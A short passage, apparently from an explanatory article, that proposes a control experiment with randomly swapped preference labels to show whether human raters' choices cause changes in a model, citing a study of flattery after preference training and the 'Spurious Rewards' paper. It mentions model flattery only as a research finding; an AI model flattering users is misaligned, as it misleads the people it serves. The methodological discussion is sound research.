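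Developers could test human ratings in a similar way by training one copy of a model on the raters' real choices and another after randomly swapping the preferred and rejected answers in half of the pairs. Both copies would train on the same answers with the same algorithm, so if only the first became more polite, the raters' choices must have made the difference. Comparing a model before and after preference training, as Yang and colleagues did for flattery, cannot establish this, because some of the change might have happened with randomly swapped ratings too. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends that researchers routinely include meaningless rewards as a control.
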